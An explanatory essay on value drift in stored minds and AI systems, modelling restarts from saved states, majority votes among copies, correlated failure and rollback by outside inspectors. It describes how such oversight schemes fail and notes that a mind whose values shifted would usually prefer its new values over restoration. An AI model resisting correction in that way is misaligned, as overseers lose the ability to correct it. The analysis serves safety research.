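The risk returns whenever the stored mind is run again. Suppose an institution consults it for a week every year for 10,000 years, always starting from the same saved state. The consultations add up to about 190 subjective years. At 0.2 percent a year, each week has a one in 26,000 chance of containing an abrupt shift, and the chance of at least one shift over all the weeks is about 32 percent. Any shift would last only until the end of that week, because the next consultation starts from the saved state again.

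That estimate treats the week as an ordinary one. A mind that wakes up after 9,000 years would have to learn what it had missed before it could judge anything, and this might be a greater shock than anything in an ordinary life. Forethought recognises the problem and suggests telling the mind only what it needs to know. Several copies could hear the facts in different ways, advise on how to brief the others, and then discuss the decision.

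Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid, though Forethought admits it can't identify and exclude every possible source. This claim is about feasibility and mainly concerns newly designed AI systems, not human emulations, which Forethought expects to drift more than necessary. Human survey data have little bearing on a mind designed to be stable, but they are more relevant to the emulations and imitations in the other proposals.

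### Restarting after every year of work

The same method could apply to long projects. Suppose a project needs 1,000 subjective years of work from the mind copied at age fifty. Its operators could run the mind continuously, or run it for one year at a time and return to the saved state after each year.

If the rate is constant at 0.2 percent a year, about two shifts are expected in a continuous run of 1,000 years, and the same number in 1,000 one-year runs with a restart after each. A shift in the continuous run affects all the later work unless the mind changes back, while a shift in a one-year run affects half a year of work on average before the restart removes it.

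| Curve | Expected shifts, one long run | Expected shifts, 1,000 restarts | Years of work after a first shift, one long run | Years of work after a shift, 1,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 568 | 1 |
| Falling as 1/age | 0.3 | 2.0 | 195 | 1 |
| Falling exponentially | 0.04 | 2.0 | 38 | 1 |

If the rate falls with age, restarts produce more shifts than one long run, because the mind never gets older than fifty. On the exponential curve, they produce about fifty times as many. Restarts still greatly reduce the amount of work done by a mind with changed values, whichever curve is correct, and a project that used them would not need to know the rate at age 500.

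The drawback of restarting is that the mind forgets what it learned in earlier runs. It could leave notes for later runs, but notes can also pass on a change of values. An argument that persuaded the mind to abandon its original commitments in run 400 might well persuade it again in run 401. Suppose the notes from a changed run have a chance c of changing the next run. On average, each original shift then affects 1/(1 − c) runs, which is two runs if c is 0.5 and ten if c is 0.9. If c is 1, every later run changes too, so restarting doesn't help.

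Restarting from a saved state can also repeat the shock of waking up as an emulation. If much of the risk comes from that shock, 1,000 restarts would repeat it 1,000 times. A project could reduce this problem by saving the mind a few years later, after it had adjusted, so that it faced the risk of those early years only once.

Forethought warns that frequently resetting human minds, or subjecting them to some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

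### Why copies may fail together

Another safeguard is to run many copies and follow the majority. Forethought proposes having systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a decision independently, so that any effectively random drift would cancel out.

Suppose eleven copies work separately for 100 years, each with a constant 0.2 percent chance per year of changing its values. Each has an 18 percent chance of having changed by the end. If the changes are independent, the chance that six or more have changed is only about 0.7 percent, so a majority vote is much more reliable than any one copy. After 1,000 years, though, each copy has an 86 percent chance of having changed, and the chance that most still hold their original values is about one in 650, so the vote is then much less reliable than any one copy.

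The original values could still win if the changed copies disagreed with one another. If the 86 percent were split evenly among ten worldviews, each would have less than 9 percent of the copies, and the original, with 14 percent, would be the largest group. But there is good reason to doubt that the copies would change in different directions.

Copies of one person share the same temperament, blind spots and memories up to the moment of copying, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest. In the extreme case, the 18 percent risk over 100 years might come entirely from one argument that occurs either to all the copies or to none. The chance that the majority has changed would then be 18 percent, whether there were eleven copies or a million. An opponent with access to one copy could also try arguments on it until one worked and then use it on the others.

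Choosing different people would make their mistakes less similar. But different people start with different values, so a vote among them would no longer show what any one person's values had been.

A project could also give copies slightly different starting conditions, run them for anything from a week to 10,000 years, and see whether their answers agree. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because copies with the same blind spot could make the same mistake.

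### Errors and improvements

All these calculations treat an unchanged mind as a success, but a slaveholder who lived 1,000 years without a shift in values would have failed to use that time to learn that slavery is wrong.

According to Forethought, an institution could avoid drift by shielding its systems from any argument that might change their values, halting progress in philosophy and, in the extreme case, halting technological progress as well. Even incoherent values could survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. Forethought hopes that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions, and suggests that it might be good to block all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

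Suppose, in the two-worldview formula, that one of the two worldviews is right and a person has a 60 percent chance of starting with it. If a mind that is wrong becomes right at 0.3 percent a year, and a mind that is right becomes wrong at 0.1 percent a year, the long-run chance of being right is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. After 1,000 years the chance would be very close to that, so deliberation would have helped. With the two rates reversed, it would fall to about 26 percent after 1,000 years. Preventing all change would keep it at 60 percent in either case.

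Surveys can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they record that someone left or joined a church but not whether that was a mistake. No one has measured whether people's values tend to change for better or worse, which matters at least as much as how often they change.

It may be impossible to define the right direction for a person's values to change. On one popular view in philosophy, people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value, for example after learning all the relevant facts. If so, there is no separate standard for checking the idealized version's values. If a novel contained no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turned altruists into egoists, an altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. Reading that novel and then a different book might also lead to different values than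 reading them in the opposite order, and neither order is obviously correct.

Some of these problems can at least be detected. Forethought suggests three signs that a mind's values have drifted: its wishes plainly contradict what the original said it wanted, a less-informed copy given a fair summary is confident that the mind has broken a rule it never wanted broken, or its conclusions depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. Checking for the effect of order is the least biased towards the original values, because it doesn't depend on whether the original would approve, but it would miss an error that the mind makes in every order. Letting the less-informed copy object catches more changes, but it would also block improvements that the original could not yet appreciate.

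Stored copies make it possible to undo a shift if somebody notices it. Suppose outsiders inspect a continuously running mind every ten years, detect 90 percent of the shifts present at each inspection, and restore an earlier version whenever they find one. If the chance of a shift stayed at 0.2 percent a year, the mind would have changed values only about 1 percent of the time. If they detected just 10 percent, that would rise to about 16 percent. People or systems outside the mind would have to decide when to restore it, since a mind that has changed will usually prefer its new values. They would also need a way to recognise real improvements to avoid undoing those as well.

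One later variant of long deliberation tries to build this judgement into the process. Real people deliberate, and at short intervals, such as an hour, they report how much of what they value was lost in becoming the person they now are. Multiplying the shares that remain gives a score for the whole process. A thousand years contains about 8.8 million hours, so an average loss of one part in ten million per hour would leave 42 percent of the original value after 1,000 years and less than 0.02 percent after 10,000. Few people could judge such small losses. If they rounded them down to zero, the score would stay perfect while their values gradually changed into ones they would have rejected at the start.
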